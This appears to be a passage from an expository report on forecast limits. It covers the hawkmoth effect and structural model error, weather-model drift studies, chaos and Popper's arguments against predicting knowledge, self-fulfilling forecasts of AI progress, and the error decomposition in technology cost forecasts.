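Twin experiments leave out model error. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that model error is a more serious obstacle to prediction than error in the starting state. In their view, a forecaster can still give trustworthy probabilities when unsure of the starting state, but not when the model's equations have even slightly the wrong form. Other philosophers deny that this holds in general. Two sets of experiments with weather models, published in 2001 and 2026, help show how much harm model error does in practice and how hard it is to distinguish from error in the starting state.

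### The demon and the two apprentices

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence, later called Laplace's demon, that could predict the future with certainty because it knew every law of nature and the exact present state of the world, and could calculate without limit. Frigg and colleagues give the demon two apprentices, who can also calculate without limit. The Senior Apprentice knows the true equations but can measure the starting state only roughly. The Freshman Apprentice has the same rough measurements and slightly wrong equations. Any harm that the Freshman suffers and the Senior avoids must therefore come from the wrong equations, which is called structural model error.

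The three of them forecast the number of fish in a pond. Let $r$ be the population as a share of the most that the pond can hold. The Freshman uses a standard equation called the logistic map, which gives next week's population from this week's:

$$r_{t+1} = 4r_t(1-r_t)$$

The fish actually follow a different rule, which the demon and the Senior know:

$$r_{t+1} = (1-\varepsilon)\,4r_t(1-r_t) + \frac{16\varepsilon}{5}\,r_t\,(1-2r_t^2+r_t^3), \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1$$

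Although the rules look different, their forecasts for the following week never differ by more than 0.005, or half a percent of the pond's capacity. If we write $u$ for $r(1-r)$, the Freshman's rule is $4u$ and the true one is $3.92u + 0.32u^2$. The Freshman's error is structural because no single multiplier of $u$ can reproduce the true rule, which multiplies $u$ by almost exactly 3.92 when the pond is nearly empty and by 4 when it is half full.

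The table follows a pond that starts 30% full. The last column uses the true rule but misreads the start as 30.2%.

| Week | True rule from 0.300 | Freshman's rule from 0.300 | True rule from 0.302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.837 | 0.840 | 0.841 |
| 2 | 0.540 | 0.538 | 0.531 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| 6 | 0.346 | 0.321 | 0.221 |
| 8 | 0.345 | 0.448 | 0.861 |
| 10 | 0.347 | 0.043 | 0.997 |

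Both mistakes ruin the forecast within ten weeks. The Freshman's forecast fails even though he has the exact starting state here. But the misread start does more damage in this example. By week 8 it has thrown the forecast off by 0.52, compared with 0.10 for the wrong rule. If forecasters issued only single numbers, there would be little reason to consider structural error worse. Frigg and colleagues base their case on forecasts that give probabilities.

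### Why probabilities absorb one error and not the other

The Senior knows that her measurement is rough, so she runs the true rule from many starting states that fit it (1,024 in the computer version). For all she knows, the real pond is just another of these runs, since it obeys the same rule. If 30% of her runs end with the pond between half and three-quarters full, the real pond has a 30% chance of ending there too. Over time the runs spread out and her probabilities become vaguer, but they remain correct given what she knew at the start.

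The Freshman does the same with his own rule. None of his runs follows the rule that governs the fish, so the real population can end up at a value that none of them reached. Frigg and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 1 into 32 equal bins and counted how many runs landed in each. The two apprentices' distributions largely overlapped after two and four weeks. After eight weeks they hardly overlapped, so the Freshman was nearly certain of outcomes that were not going to happen.

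To check that this was not bad luck, they repeated the calculation from 2,048 random starting points. They measured the disagreement between the Freshman's probabilities $p_F$ and the Senior's $p_T$ by relative entropy:

$$S = \sum_i p_F(i)\,\ln\frac{p_F(i)}{p_T(i)}$$

The relative entropy is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it could reach about 10.4 in this set-up. At eight weeks, the Freshman's probabilities were close to the Senior's in only about a quarter of the cases. In almost half, the relative entropy was 7 or more. At a value of 7, the Freshman typically gives the outcomes he expects about 1,100 times the probability the Senior gives them.

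The Freshman can go bankrupt even if he sticks to four-week forecasts, which look fine. Frigg and colleagues have him open a casino where customers bet on which bin the population will be in four weeks later. He sets fair odds using his own probabilities, so a bin to which he gives a 1 in 50 chance pays £50 for a £1 bet. If its real chance is 1 in 10, he pays out £5 on average for every £1 he takes. Nine customers start with £1,000 each and know nothing that the casino doesn't. Each always stakes a tenth of their money on bins within one band of probability, such as 1/16 to 1/8. After 2,500 rounds, seven have at least ten times their starting money and two are bankrupt. In 2,048 repetitions, with the casino given £1 million, most casinos failed within a few rounds and the last survivor failed after 40.

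The casino does better once it stops offering very long odds. If it treats every outcome as having at least a 5% chance, only two of the nine customers still win. One wins with a floor of 10%, and none with a floor of 20%. These adjusted figures are no longer probabilities, because they can add up to more than 100%. With a floor of 20%, an event the model gives a 95% chance keeps its 95%, while the figure for it not happening rises from 5% to 20%. Frigg and colleagues accept this. They think someone who knows the model is faulty should not hold beliefs as precise as its probabilities.

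A more familiar remedy is to average many different models. The paper argues that nobody can list all the possible models or say how much weight each deserves, and that the true one may not be on any list. This is a good reason to doubt that averaging can restore the Senior's guarantee. It doesn't show that an average would do as badly as the Freshman's single model, and the paper didn't test averaging in the casino.

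The two apprentices' distributions for the pond also differ most at intermediate lead times. By weeks 16 and 32 they had become similar again, because both were approaching the population's long-run pattern, which doesn't depend on the starting point. The Freshman could therefore say roughly how often the pond is nearly full over many years. Frigg and colleagues warn that similar rules don't always have similar long-run patterns, and that some systems, including the climate, have no fixed long-run pattern.

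### From one pond to all nonlinear models

Erica Thompson, a researcher at the London School of Economics, introduced the name "hawkmoth effect" in 2013 for sensitivity to the form of a model, by analogy with the butterfly effect, which is sensitivity to the starting state. The name reflects her view that errors in a model's form get too little attention, since hawkmoths are better camouflaged and less photogenic than butterflies.

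One pond is not enough to show that the effect is common, so Frigg and colleagues turn to the mathematics of structural stability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if every small enough change to its equations leaves its trajectories almost unchanged. Stephen Smale proved in 1966 that some systems cannot even be approximated by structurally stable ones. Frigg and colleagues infer that forecasters should expect nonlinear models to be unstable in this sense until someone shows otherwise. They call this a plausibility argument and say they know of no rigorous proof.

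Their demand has a precedent. According to *Sensitivity Analysis*, a teaching guide to testing how a model's output depends on its assumptions, the physicist Pierre Duhem held that a reliable model should lead to about the same conclusions when its assumptions are only approximately right. The guide lists the hawkmoth effect as one reason models can fail this test.

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, agree that small differences between models sometimes matter a great deal. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached New York in 2012, ECMWF's forecasts showed it coming ashore there, while the American weather service's showed it heading out to sea. They also accept that most of the error growth in weather forecasts comes from the models. But they deny that mathematics makes nonlinear models normally this sensitive to small changes. Climate modellers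 report that most small changes to their models have little effect on the results.

Their main objection is that a lack of structural stability implies much less than chaos does. Structural stability is a guarantee about every nearby model, so a single exception breaks it. That exception may be very unusual, and its effect may be tiny and take any length of time to appear. In a chaotic system, almost every small error in the starting state grows, at a rate forecasters can measure. The calculator forecast, for example, failed after about 13 doublings of its error. Forecasters can't do a similar calculation for a lack of structural stability, because it comes with no growth rate and no measure of distance between models. Nabergall and colleagues point out that the solar system is not structurally stable either, and that astronomers predict it very well.

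They add that the mathematics does not apply to the Freshman's rule. The standard definition covers only reversible rules, where each state has one possible predecessor, but in the pond a population of 0.84 could have come from 0.3 or 0.7. If we stretched the definition to include such rules, a rule that always gives the same number, whatever the population, would count as unstable too.

### Is the pond a typical case?

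Nabergall and colleagues prove two theorems to show that the pond is a poor guide to what small model errors usually do. This would weaken it as a warning, even one that doesn't rely on the general mathematics. Both theorems concern the claim that the two rules are close because their forecasts for the next week are similar.

The first theorem shows that mixing a small enough amount of any rule into another with the same limited range keeps the next-step forecasts as close as we like to the original ones. By this standard, every rule has neighbours that behave in every possible way later on, including some that diverge at once and others that never do. It is therefore unsurprising that the logistic map has a neighbour that diverges within eight weeks, and finding one doesn't show how often a modeller would make that mistake by accident.

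According to the second theorem, infinitely many polynomials have large coefficients yet stay close to zero everywhere between 0 and 1. A similar polynomial is $x^2(1-x)^2$, which never exceeds 0.0625 in that range but equals 36 when $x$ is 3. The change to the Freshman's rule behaves similarly. When $r = 3$, his rule gives −24 and the true one gives −12. Nabergall and colleagues conclude that the change is large and only looks small in the range shown.

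The second theorem seems the weaker objection, because a pond cannot be three times full, so what the rules would do there doesn't affect any forecast. The first is stronger, but it also supports part of the original warning. Forecasters often judge a model by how well it predicts the next step, because they can check that soonest. The theorem implies that passing this test does not rule out large errors later. The pond shows that a model can be very accurate in the short run and badly misleading soon after, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

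Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, respond that the criticisms fail. They claim that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error places limits in principle on its ability to give probabilities that people can act on. The broader 2014 version applied to any nonlinear model with the slightest structural error. The conditional version does not depend on instability being common, but a forecaster has to find out whether a model is unstable before applying the claim to it. The objection about timing still applies, because a limit in principle might lie a week or a million years ahead.

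The dispute is partly about definitions and partly about the burden of proof. *Climate modelling and structural stability* notes that "sensitive dependence" needs a precise definition for models as well as for starting states, and Nabergall and colleagues could not find a satisfactory one for models. Frigg and colleagues would have forecasters show that a model is stable before anyone relies on its probabilities, whereas Nabergall and colleagues would look at each model's record. The second policy is easier to follow, but it can't be applied to forecasts of unprecedented events because they have no record.

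### When each error does more harm

A simple calculation shows why neither error is always the worse one. Suppose that at each step the existing error is multiplied by $\lambda$, and the faulty model adds a fixed new error $\delta$. If the starting error is $e_0$, then after $n$ steps the total is

$$e_n = \lambda^n e_0 + \delta\,(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^{n-1})$$

The first term comes from the starting state and the second from the model. The table compares a starting error of 1 with a model that adds 0.1 of error at every step.

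| Each step multiplies errors by | Harm from the start after 10 steps | Harm from the model after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (chaotic) | 1,024 | 102.3 |
| 1 (neutral) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 (settling down, like coffee) | 0.001 | 0.2 |

In a chaotic system, the error that the model adds in the first step grows just as a starting error would, and later additions have less time to grow. A model that adds an error of 0.1 per step therefore does about as much harm as a starting error of 0.1. In a system that settles down, the starting error fades while the model keeps adding more. This calculation assumes that errors are small and that the model always errs in the same direction, which is not always true of real systems. Still, it suggests that the relative harm depends on how large the model's error per step is compared with the starting error, and that chaos is no reason to blame the model first.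 Researchers have tried to measure how the two errors compare in weather forecasting.

### How long can a weather model stay close to the weather?

Orrell, Smith and colleagues made such a measurement in *Model error in weather forecasting* (2001), for the model ECMWF then used for its daily forecasts. (Leonard Smith also worked on the demon argument.) They started the model from the best estimate of the atmosphere, ran it for six hours and recorded the error. Then they restarted it from the new best estimate and repeated the process. They added up these errors, taking their directions into account, and called the total the drift. Each restart brings the model back close to the real weather, so starting errors have little time to grow and the drift mostly comes from errors in the model.

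Drift limits how accurate a forecast can be from any starting state. Suppose the model drifts 10 units east over two days. If we start it exactly right, it ends 10 units too far east. The best we can do is start it 5 units too far west, so that it ends 5 units too far east and is never more than 5 units wrong. Orrell and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a similar limit applies to models with very many variables, where on average no run can be expected to stay closer to the real weather than half the drift. A run *shadows* the real weather if it stays within a chosen distance of it.

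They combined errors in wind and temperature north of 30°N into one score. ECMWF's allowance for uncertainty in the starting state was about 45 units. The average drift was 138 units in six hours and 315 in a day. A model run that stays within 45 units of the weather can drift by at most 90, from 45 units on one side to 45 on the other. The drift reached 90 in roughly four hours. After that, no starting state within the allowance could be expected to keep the model within 45 units of the weather.

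The errors also grew fastest at the beginning, roughly with the square root of time, whereas errors due to chaos should grow slowly at first and then faster. Orrell and colleagues explain this by noting that the directions of the daily errors were almost unrelated from one day to the next, so three days of errors add up to about 1.8 times the error of a single day, not three times. They concluded that model error dominated forecasts for the first three days. They also traced much of the later error due to chaos to the model, which pushed the forecast off course by an amount that chaos then enlarged.

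They tested the method against a known truth by treating a finer ECMWF model as the real atmosphere. They then adjusted the starting states of two coarser models to try to make them follow it for two days. The drift implied that the coarser models could get no closer than about 80 and 55 units. After 50 rounds of adjustment, the closest the models came was 114 and 82. A longer search might have done better, but the result fits the predicted bound.

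This is good evidence that model error can matter more than starting error in a real forecasting system, but it does not measure the accuracy of today's forecasts. The tests covered only the winter of 1999–2000, and some used only five starting dates. The result also depends on what is measured. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard summary of the weather about five kilometres up, the pattern that Orrell and colleagues associate with model error dominated for only about a day. The "real weather" in these tests was also an estimate made with the help of the model. Orrell and colleagues warn that a graph of growing errors is not enough to distinguish a bad model from a bad starting point, and regard shadowing as the better test.

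### Dividing the blame

The cup of coffee shows why the separation is hard. The forecast was 44.4 °C after half an hour. Suppose that the thermometer then reads 45.2 °C. Any of these mistakes would explain the difference exactly:

| Mistake | What it implies after two hours |
|---|---|
| The coffee started at 82 °C, not 80 °C | 21.7 °C |
| The cooling rate $k$ is 0.0289, not 0.03 | 21.9 °C |
| The room is at 21.4 °C, not 20 °C | 23.0 °C |

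A second reading at two hours would show whether the error came from the room temperature, but it would barely help us tell the other two possible causes apart. It is useful only if the cooling law has the right form. If the law is also in doubt, we could change the law to fit any second reading.

Vonich and Hakim found the same problem on a global scale in November 2026. In their earlier work, which produced the 30-day hindcasts, they had adjusted GraphCast's starting state until its forecast matched the weather that followed. This time they also tried adjusting the model while leaving the starting state alone. They used low-rank adaptation, a technique from language model training that adds a small set of corrections to a neural network and leaves its original numbers fixed. For 36 dates in 2017, they fitted the following ten days in three ways.

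| What they adjusted | Reduction in ten-day error |
|---|---|
| Starting state only | 79% |
| Model only | 76% |
| Both | 80% |

Correcting the model improved the forecasts almost as much as correcting the starting state, although it used only about 180,000 adjustable numbers instead of 10.8 million. Vonich and Hakim then moved in stages from correcting almost only the model to correcting almost only the starting state. On a slightly different measure, the improvement stayed between 74% and 80% throughout. Someone who saw only the improved forecasts could not have told whether the model or the starting state had caused the original errors.

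### A second model as referee

Vonich and Hakim had previously tried their finished starting states in Pangu-Weather to see how far the adjustments only offset faults in GraphCast. To separate errors in the starting state from errors in GraphCast, they now used Pangu-Weather as a check during the fitting itself. At each round, their program calculated a small change to the starting state and a small change to GraphCast, then tried the new starting state in both models.

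- If both forecasts improved, the program kept the change to the starting state.
- If only GraphCast's forecast improved, the program discarded that change and adjusted GraphCast instead.
- If GraphCast's forecast did not improve, the program changed nothing.

Without the referee, the adjusted starting states cut GraphCast's error by 79% and Pangu-Weather's by 14%, a gap of 64 percentage points before rounding. With the referee, the reductions were 31% and 21%, and the gap fell to 10 points. GraphCast lost little accuracy overall, since the new starting states and the model corrections together cut its error by 75%. Most of the improvement that had seemed to come from better data could therefore come from changing the model.

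The narrower gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 54 points by which it shrank, about 48 came from the starting states helping GraphCast less, and only about 7 from their helping Pangu-Weather more (the figures are rounded). We should also expect some rise for Pangu-Weather, since the program kept only changes that improved its forecasts. A third model that played no part in the fitting would be a fairer test. Vonich and Hakim call for more models and for independent observations. They point out that the two models may share faults, which checking one against the other would miss, and that the record of past weather used as the truth contains errors.

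The model corrections are also hard to interpret. With the original starting states, they improved the forecast by 7% on the first day but made it 9% worse by the fifth, whereas repairing a fault in GraphCast should have helped from any starting state. Each correction worked only with the starting state fitted alongside it, so it may have been tailored to one stretch of weather. A more flexible version, with a separate model correction for each day, cut the error by 87%, but Vonich and Hakim cannot say how much of that is overfitting. The same doubt now applies to their 30-day hindcasts, which they had taken as evidence for a longer intrinsic limit.

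The error record of a single model therefore cannot show how much of the error came from the starting state and how much from the model. Separating the two requires outside information, such as a second model with different faults, a separate measurement of the starting state, or a well-founded reason to trust the form of the equations. The same is true of a growth curve fitted to AI results. If its forecast was too low, the curve may have started too low or risen too slowly.

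## Does AI development set a limit that no forecaster could pass?

Nobody has shown that the overall pace of AI development becomes unpredictable beyond any particular lead time. Some details, such as the content of future discoveries, are probably unpredictable in principle. Researchers cannot estimate a limit by running a twin experiment, because AI development has no agreed equations. The case for a limit therefore rests on more general arguments about chaos, the impossibility of knowing a discovery before anyone makes it, the effect of forecasts on events, and choices that people have yet to make.

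### Chaos and the game of pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) uses a simplified pinball table to show how quickly chaos can make a ball's path unpredictable, even for someone who calculates perfectly. Three round disks, each 2 cm in radius, stand at least 5 cm apart on a flat, frictionless table. The ball moves at constant speed and changes direction only when it hits a disk. The player tries to keep it bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

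Imagine two balls approaching a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance $b_0$ apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at points where its surface faces slightly different directions. For a disk of radius $R$, those directions differ by an angle of at least $b_0/R$, and the bounce doubles the difference. By the time the balls have crossed a gap of length $L$ to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

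$$b_1 = \frac{2L}{R}\,b_0 = 5\,b_0$$

Every further bounce multiplies the distance by at least five again.

| Bounces | Error if the start is known to 0.1 mm | Error if the start is known to the width of an atom |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 mm | 0.0000001 mm |
| 2 | 2.5 mm | 0.0000025 mm |
| 4 | 62.5 mm | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | Path unknown | 0.04 mm |
| 12 | Path unknown | 24 mm |

After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown larger than a disk's radius, so a ball aimed at the middle of a disk might miss it. In the meteorologists' terms, 12 bounces is the intrinsic limit. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre has a practical limit of three or four bounces, and making the launcher a million times more accurate would add fewer than nine.

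Heninger treats the size of an atom as the smallest possible error because, in quantum mechanics, fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. The true limit is probably smaller. For an 80-gram ball, the uncertainty principle alone would allow a precision of roughly $10^{-17}$ m, ten million times finer than an atom. But that would make only ten more bounces predictable, so the argument does not depend on the exact limit.

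In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) extend the argument to a superintelligence, meaning something with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics. It could not predict a chaotic system for long either, so they conclude that it could not become very good at tasks that depend on such predictions. They think this limit probably applies to predicting some human behaviour, which might make people harder to manipulate. They also grant that the statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable when the details are not, although in some systems the statistics also shift unpredictably.

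Critics accept the arithmetic but deny that a limit on prediction is also a limit on skill. Heninger himself observes that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that returns it to them, so they can keep scoring without predicting a dozen bounces. Critics add that if chaos made effective planning impossible, people couldn't plan effectively either. They also point out that small pushes have large effects on a chaotic system, so a fast enough controller can steer it. *Chaos in Humans* (2023), from the research group AI Impacts, says such control requires corrections that are of the same sort as the disturbances and come before the errors have grown too large.

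These replies concern what a superintelligence could do. A forecaster only observes, so a limit on prediction would still apply if AI development were chaotic. The pinball calculation does not support the premise that it is. Tiny accidents would have to keep growing until they changed the quantity being forecast, but people in AI development correct many accidents, much as a pinball player does with the flippers. A company can repeat a failed training run, and if one team overlooks an idea, a rival may find it a few months later.

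The evidence on whether societies are chaotic is thin. According to AI Impacts, chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour can both occur at every scale from molecules to societies. Single neurons can behave chaotically, but a non-chaotic layer between atoms and behaviour would average out chance events among atoms before they affected what anyone did. Some of the clearest evidence of chaos in groups of people comes from traffic flow. The evidence from financial markets is doubtful, partly because traders who found a pattern would exploit it until it disappeared. AI Impacts leaves open whether history as a whole is chaotic, since historians disagree about whether one person can have a lasting effect on it.

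*Large predictions in history* (2013) makes a more modest case against long-range social forecasts, based on complexity and path dependence. Causes that are predictable in isolation can have unpredictable effects together, and details of the starting situation can shape the outcome. An early accident can therefore matter for decades even if its effects don't grow exponentially. Which company leads, or which chip design most researchers use, may well depend on such accidents.

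To work out how far ahead chaos would let anyone forecast, we would also need to know how fast small differences grow. A difference of 0.1% has to double about ten times to become as large as the quantity being forecast. If differences between two nearly identical AI industries doubled every month, the limit would be less than a year. If they doubled every five years, it would be about fifty years. Nobody has measured this rate. AI Impacts concludes that activity in a human brain can become inherently unpredictable in less than a second, so chaos may well prevent anyone from forecasting the day on which a given researcher has an idea, but it sets no known limit on forecasts of the frontier time horizon.

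### Can anyone predict knowledge that nobody has yet?

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked the belief that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict its course. Jordan's *Philosophy and Ideology* (1963) describes a confident version of that belief, held by the Soviet theorist Nikolai Bukharin. He thought Marxists could predict the direction of social change but not its timing, because they did not know how fast social processes move. Most AI forecasters likewise expect capabilities to rise but disagree about the dates.

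The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's own outline of his argument, which has three main steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.

Popper defended the second step by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery in full would already have made it. He admitted that this was not a logical proof, but said he had proved elsewhere that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

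The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made a similar argument in *After Virtue* (1981) about what he called "radical conceptual innovation". His example, mentioned in The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, was the wheel. Nobody could have predicted its invention, because the prediction would have had to explain what a wheel is, and anyone who could explain that had already invented it.

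Neither argument obviously applies to the rate of progress. Suppose someone has filled in about ten crossword answers an hour all week. Nobody can say which answers she will find in the next hour without solving the clues first, but it is reasonable to expect about ten. Similarly, a forecaster can predict that the time horizon will double in four months without describing the methods that will double it. MacIntyre allowed for this sort of knowledge. Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, a teaching outline of his book, lists statistical regularities among the things he considered predictable, along with scheduled behaviour and the normal workings of nature and society.

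Popper also limited his conclusion, accepting that economists, for example, can test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. But his conclusion still applies to developments that depend on new knowledge, as AI progress does. Whether the rate of progress is predictable therefore depends on whether discoveries, like crossword answers, are frequent enough and similar enough in effect.

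Other philosophers reject more of the argument. *On an argument for the impossibility of prediction in the social sciences* examines the claim that history depends on "original acts" that nobody can predict in detail. It concludes that such acts, in the ordinary sense of the term, are predictable in principle. Defining "original act" more narrowly can make such acts unpredictable, but social developments do not depend on acts of that narrower kind. In *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, Marcuse (1959) objected that knowledge changes history only once society accepts it, which depends on society's needs and abilities. If so, forecasters would have some warning, since a method may be public for a while before companies can afford to use it at scale.

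Popper's separate distinction between laws and trends is a more serious problem for anyone extending a growth curve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that laws, in his view, hold universally, while trends may stop or reverse when the conditions behind them change. He named technical progress as a trend that encourages people to confuse the two. The time-horizon curve is a trend in this sense. In the crossword, progress could slow because the remaining clues are harder, or speed up because the solver notices a theme that gives away all the long answers at once.

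Suppose that discoveries large enough to change the rate of AI progress arrive at random, once every ten years on average. The chance that the present trend lasts without such a discovery is then:

| Lead time | Chance of no rate-changing discovery |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% |
| 2 years | 82% |
| 5 years | 61% |
| 10 years | 37% |

On this view, forecasts of the rate of discovery become gradually less certain as the lead time grows, rather than suddenly failing at some point. A forecaster who knew the average frequency of discoveries could calculate how much less certain. But nobody can forecast the full content of a discovery before someone makes it, however short the lead time. If the company that makes the discovery keeps it secret, outsiders can fail to forecast its content even afterwards.

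Conceptual innovation is another problem for long forecasts. Before METR introduced the time horizon in 2025, nobody could have forecast its value. By 2035, people may judge AI by measures that nobody has thought of yet, so even an accurate forecast of the time horizon in that year could be of little interest.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike a weather forecast, an AI forecast can affect what it predicts. A prediction of rapid progress may attract investment that speeds progress up, or alarm politicians into slowing it down. A published forecast might still be right by more than luck, even though publishing it can change the facts it was based on.

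Two papers from 1954 showed that this does not follow. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts that sway voters. Suppose the forecaster knows how people would react to every possible forecast. If a small change in the forecast always causes only a small change in the outcome, and both stay within the same fixed range, then at least one forecast will come true if published.

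When the forecast is a single number and the outcome changes continuously with the published forecast, at least one possible forecast must match the outcome exactly. The outcome cannot be lower than the forecast if the forecaster publishes the lowest possible value, or higher if the forecaster publishes the highest. Somewhere in that range, the two must therefore be equal.

For example, suppose the best AI would reach a time horizon of 100 hours by a certain date if nobody published a forecast. Suppose also that publishing a forecast of $f$ hours makes people more cautious, which shortens the time horizon reached by $0.25f$ hours. The outcome is then $100 - 0.25f$ hours.

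| Published forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 100 hours | 75 hours |
| 75 hours | 81.25 hours |
| 80 hours | 80 hours |

A forecaster who ignores the reaction will publish 100 and be wrong. One who allows for it will publish 80 and be right.

The result can fail if people react abruptly. Suppose the horizon will reach 100 hours without a pause. Governments ignore any forecast below 90 hours, but respond to a forecast of 90 or more with a pause that holds the horizon at 50. No single-number forecast can then come true, because any forecast below 90 leads to 100 hours and any other leads to 50.

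Publishing probabilities can help if the reaction is less certain. Suppose governments react to the average of the published forecast, and the chance of a pause rises steadily from zero when that average is 60 hours to 100% when it is 100 hours. The forecaster could publish a 56% chance of 100 hours and a 44% chance of 50, which averages about 78 hours. That average produces a 44% chance of a pause, so the published probabilities are correct.

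When a forecast encourages what it predicts, more than one forecast may be correct. Suppose that investors respond to any forecast up to 50 hours by spending enough to reach 40, and to any forecast of 90 or more by spending enough to reach 100. Between 50 and 90, the result rises steadily with the forecast. Forecasts of 40, 70 and 100 hours would all come true. The forecaster cannot choose among them by studying AI more closely, because the choice of forecast decides the outcome.

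The 1954 papers prove that a correct public forecast can exist, but it would be hard to find for AI development. Forecasters have little data on how investors and governments respond to their forecasts, and they publish conflicting forecasts at the same time. This problem mainly affects forecasts made years ahead about quantities that matter to investors or governments, because new data centres and laws take time. A forecast of next month's time horizon can do little to change the result. A forecaster could also avoid the problem at any lead time by keeping the forecast secret, so it limits public forecasts, not the predictability of AI itself.

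### Choices that people have not made

A slowdown could also happen for reasons unrelated to any forecast. Suppose governments have not decided whether to impose one, and nothing about the present determines what they will decide. Then even a forecaster who knew everything about AI could not predict with certainty the date of a milestone that depends on their decision.

The main objection is that a free choice may still be easy to predict. *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* gives the example of a landlord, who will predictably be upset if a tenant stops paying rent. Governments are harder to predict, but they hold votes on known dates and often announce their plans. Forecasters can therefore put a probability on a slowdown, though with less evidence than they have when they extend a capability trend.

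Many forecasters prefer to treat the choice as a condition, predicting that AI will reach a given level by a given date if there is no major slowdown. Popper thought most scientific predictions are conditional in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explained an unconditional prediction, such as the date of an eclipse, as a conditional prediction combined with knowledge that its conditions hold. Astronomers have that knowledge because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat. Popper denied that modern society resembles the solar system in these ways.

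Making forecasts conditional also has practical advantages. It separates questions about technology from questions about politics, and different experts may be better placed to answer each. It also helps readers who will make the choice themselves. A minister deciding whether to support a slowdown wants to know what would follow from each option, and has little use for a forecast of her own decision.

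For everyone else, the uncertainty remains. Suppose that an AI has an 80% chance of reaching a one-month time horizon by a certain date without a slowdown, and a 20% chance with one. If $s$ is the probability of a slowdown, the overall chance is

$$0.8\,(1-s) + 0.2\,s$$

This is 74% if a slowdown has a 10% chance and 50% if it has an even chance. An investor who accepts both conditional forecasts still needs to know $s$, so stating the condition removes the limit only for people who control the choice. The limit matters less at short lead times, because companies have already bought the chips they will use for the next few months. However, a government could still affect the public frontier quickly by forbidding releases.

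A conditional forecast can also mislead, because rapid progress may make a slowdown more likely. Suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast path or a slow one, and a slowdown would reduce the time horizon by a quarter on either path.

| | Fast path | Slow path |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a slowdown | 60% | 10% |
| Time horizon without a slowdown | 400 hours | 100 hours |
| Time horizon with a slowdown | 300 hours | 75 hours |

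If a slowdown happens, there is an 86% chance that AI is on the fast path, and the expected horizon is 268 hours. If no slowdown happens, the expected horizon is only 192 hours. In this example slowdowns always slow AI down, but someone comparing the two forecasts might conclude that slowdowns speed it up. The minister needs a forecast of what would happen if she imposed a slowdown, which is different from what we should expect on learning that one had occurred.

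## How much forecast error can be shown to be irreducible when there are no known equations?

Without trusted equations, nobody can measure exactly how much of a forecast's error is irreducible, meaning that it would remain however well a forecaster used the available information. Researchers can still put bounds on it, and have tried to do so for the cost of technologies, children's school grades, the spread of tweets and the training of small AI models. Each result holds only for a particular model or dataset, because a better model or more data can explain what had looked like noise.

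### Separating future noise from a wrong trend

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a simple model of how the cost of a technology changes. Let $y_t$ be the logarithm of the cost in year $t$. Each year it changes by a steady amount $\mu$, the trend, plus a random shock $n_t$:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The shocks are independent, with variance $K^2$, and their effects are permanent, so a shock that lowers the cost in one year also lowers it in every later year.

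The forecaster doesn't know $\mu$, so she averages the last $m$ yearly changes and extends that average $\tau$ years ahead. Her forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- **Future noise.** Each of the next $\tau$ years brings a shock with variance $K^2$. The variances of independent shocks add up, so together they contribute $\tau K^2$.
- **Error in the estimated trend.** An average of $m$ changes has variance $K^2/m$. Extending the trend over $\tau$ years multiplies the error by $\tau$ and the variance by $\tau^2$, so this contributes $\tau^2K^2/m$.

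Past and future shocks are independent, so we can add the two:

$$\text{variance of the forecast error} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

Within this model, the noise term is irreducible because a longer record does not reduce it. The trend term is a parameter error, which shrinks as the record grows.

For a three-year forecast from six years of data, the terms in the bracket are 3 and 1.5, so error in the trend estimate accounts for a third of the variance. With two years of data, the terms are 3 and 4.5, and the share from trend error rises to 60%. In general, this share is $\tau/(m+\tau)$.

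| Lead time | 2 years of data | 6 years of data | 16 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33% | 14% | 6% |
| 3 years | 60% | 33% | 16% |
| 10 years | 83% | 63% | 38% |

The two terms are equal when the forecast's lead time equals the length of the record. At shorter lead times, future noise is the larger term, and a longer record would reduce the error only a little.

These shares don't depend on $K$, but the size of the error does, and the forecaster has to estimate $K$ from the same few years. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond multiply the expected squared error, relative to the estimated noise, by $(m-1)/(m-3)$, where $m$ is the number of yearly changes. With five changes the factor is 2. With three or fewer the expected squared error is infinite, so two years of data are far too few to estimate the forecast's uncertainty. The formula also leaves out error in measuring today's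 value, which matters more for AI time horizons than for the price of a chemical.

### Thousands of forecasts of past technologies

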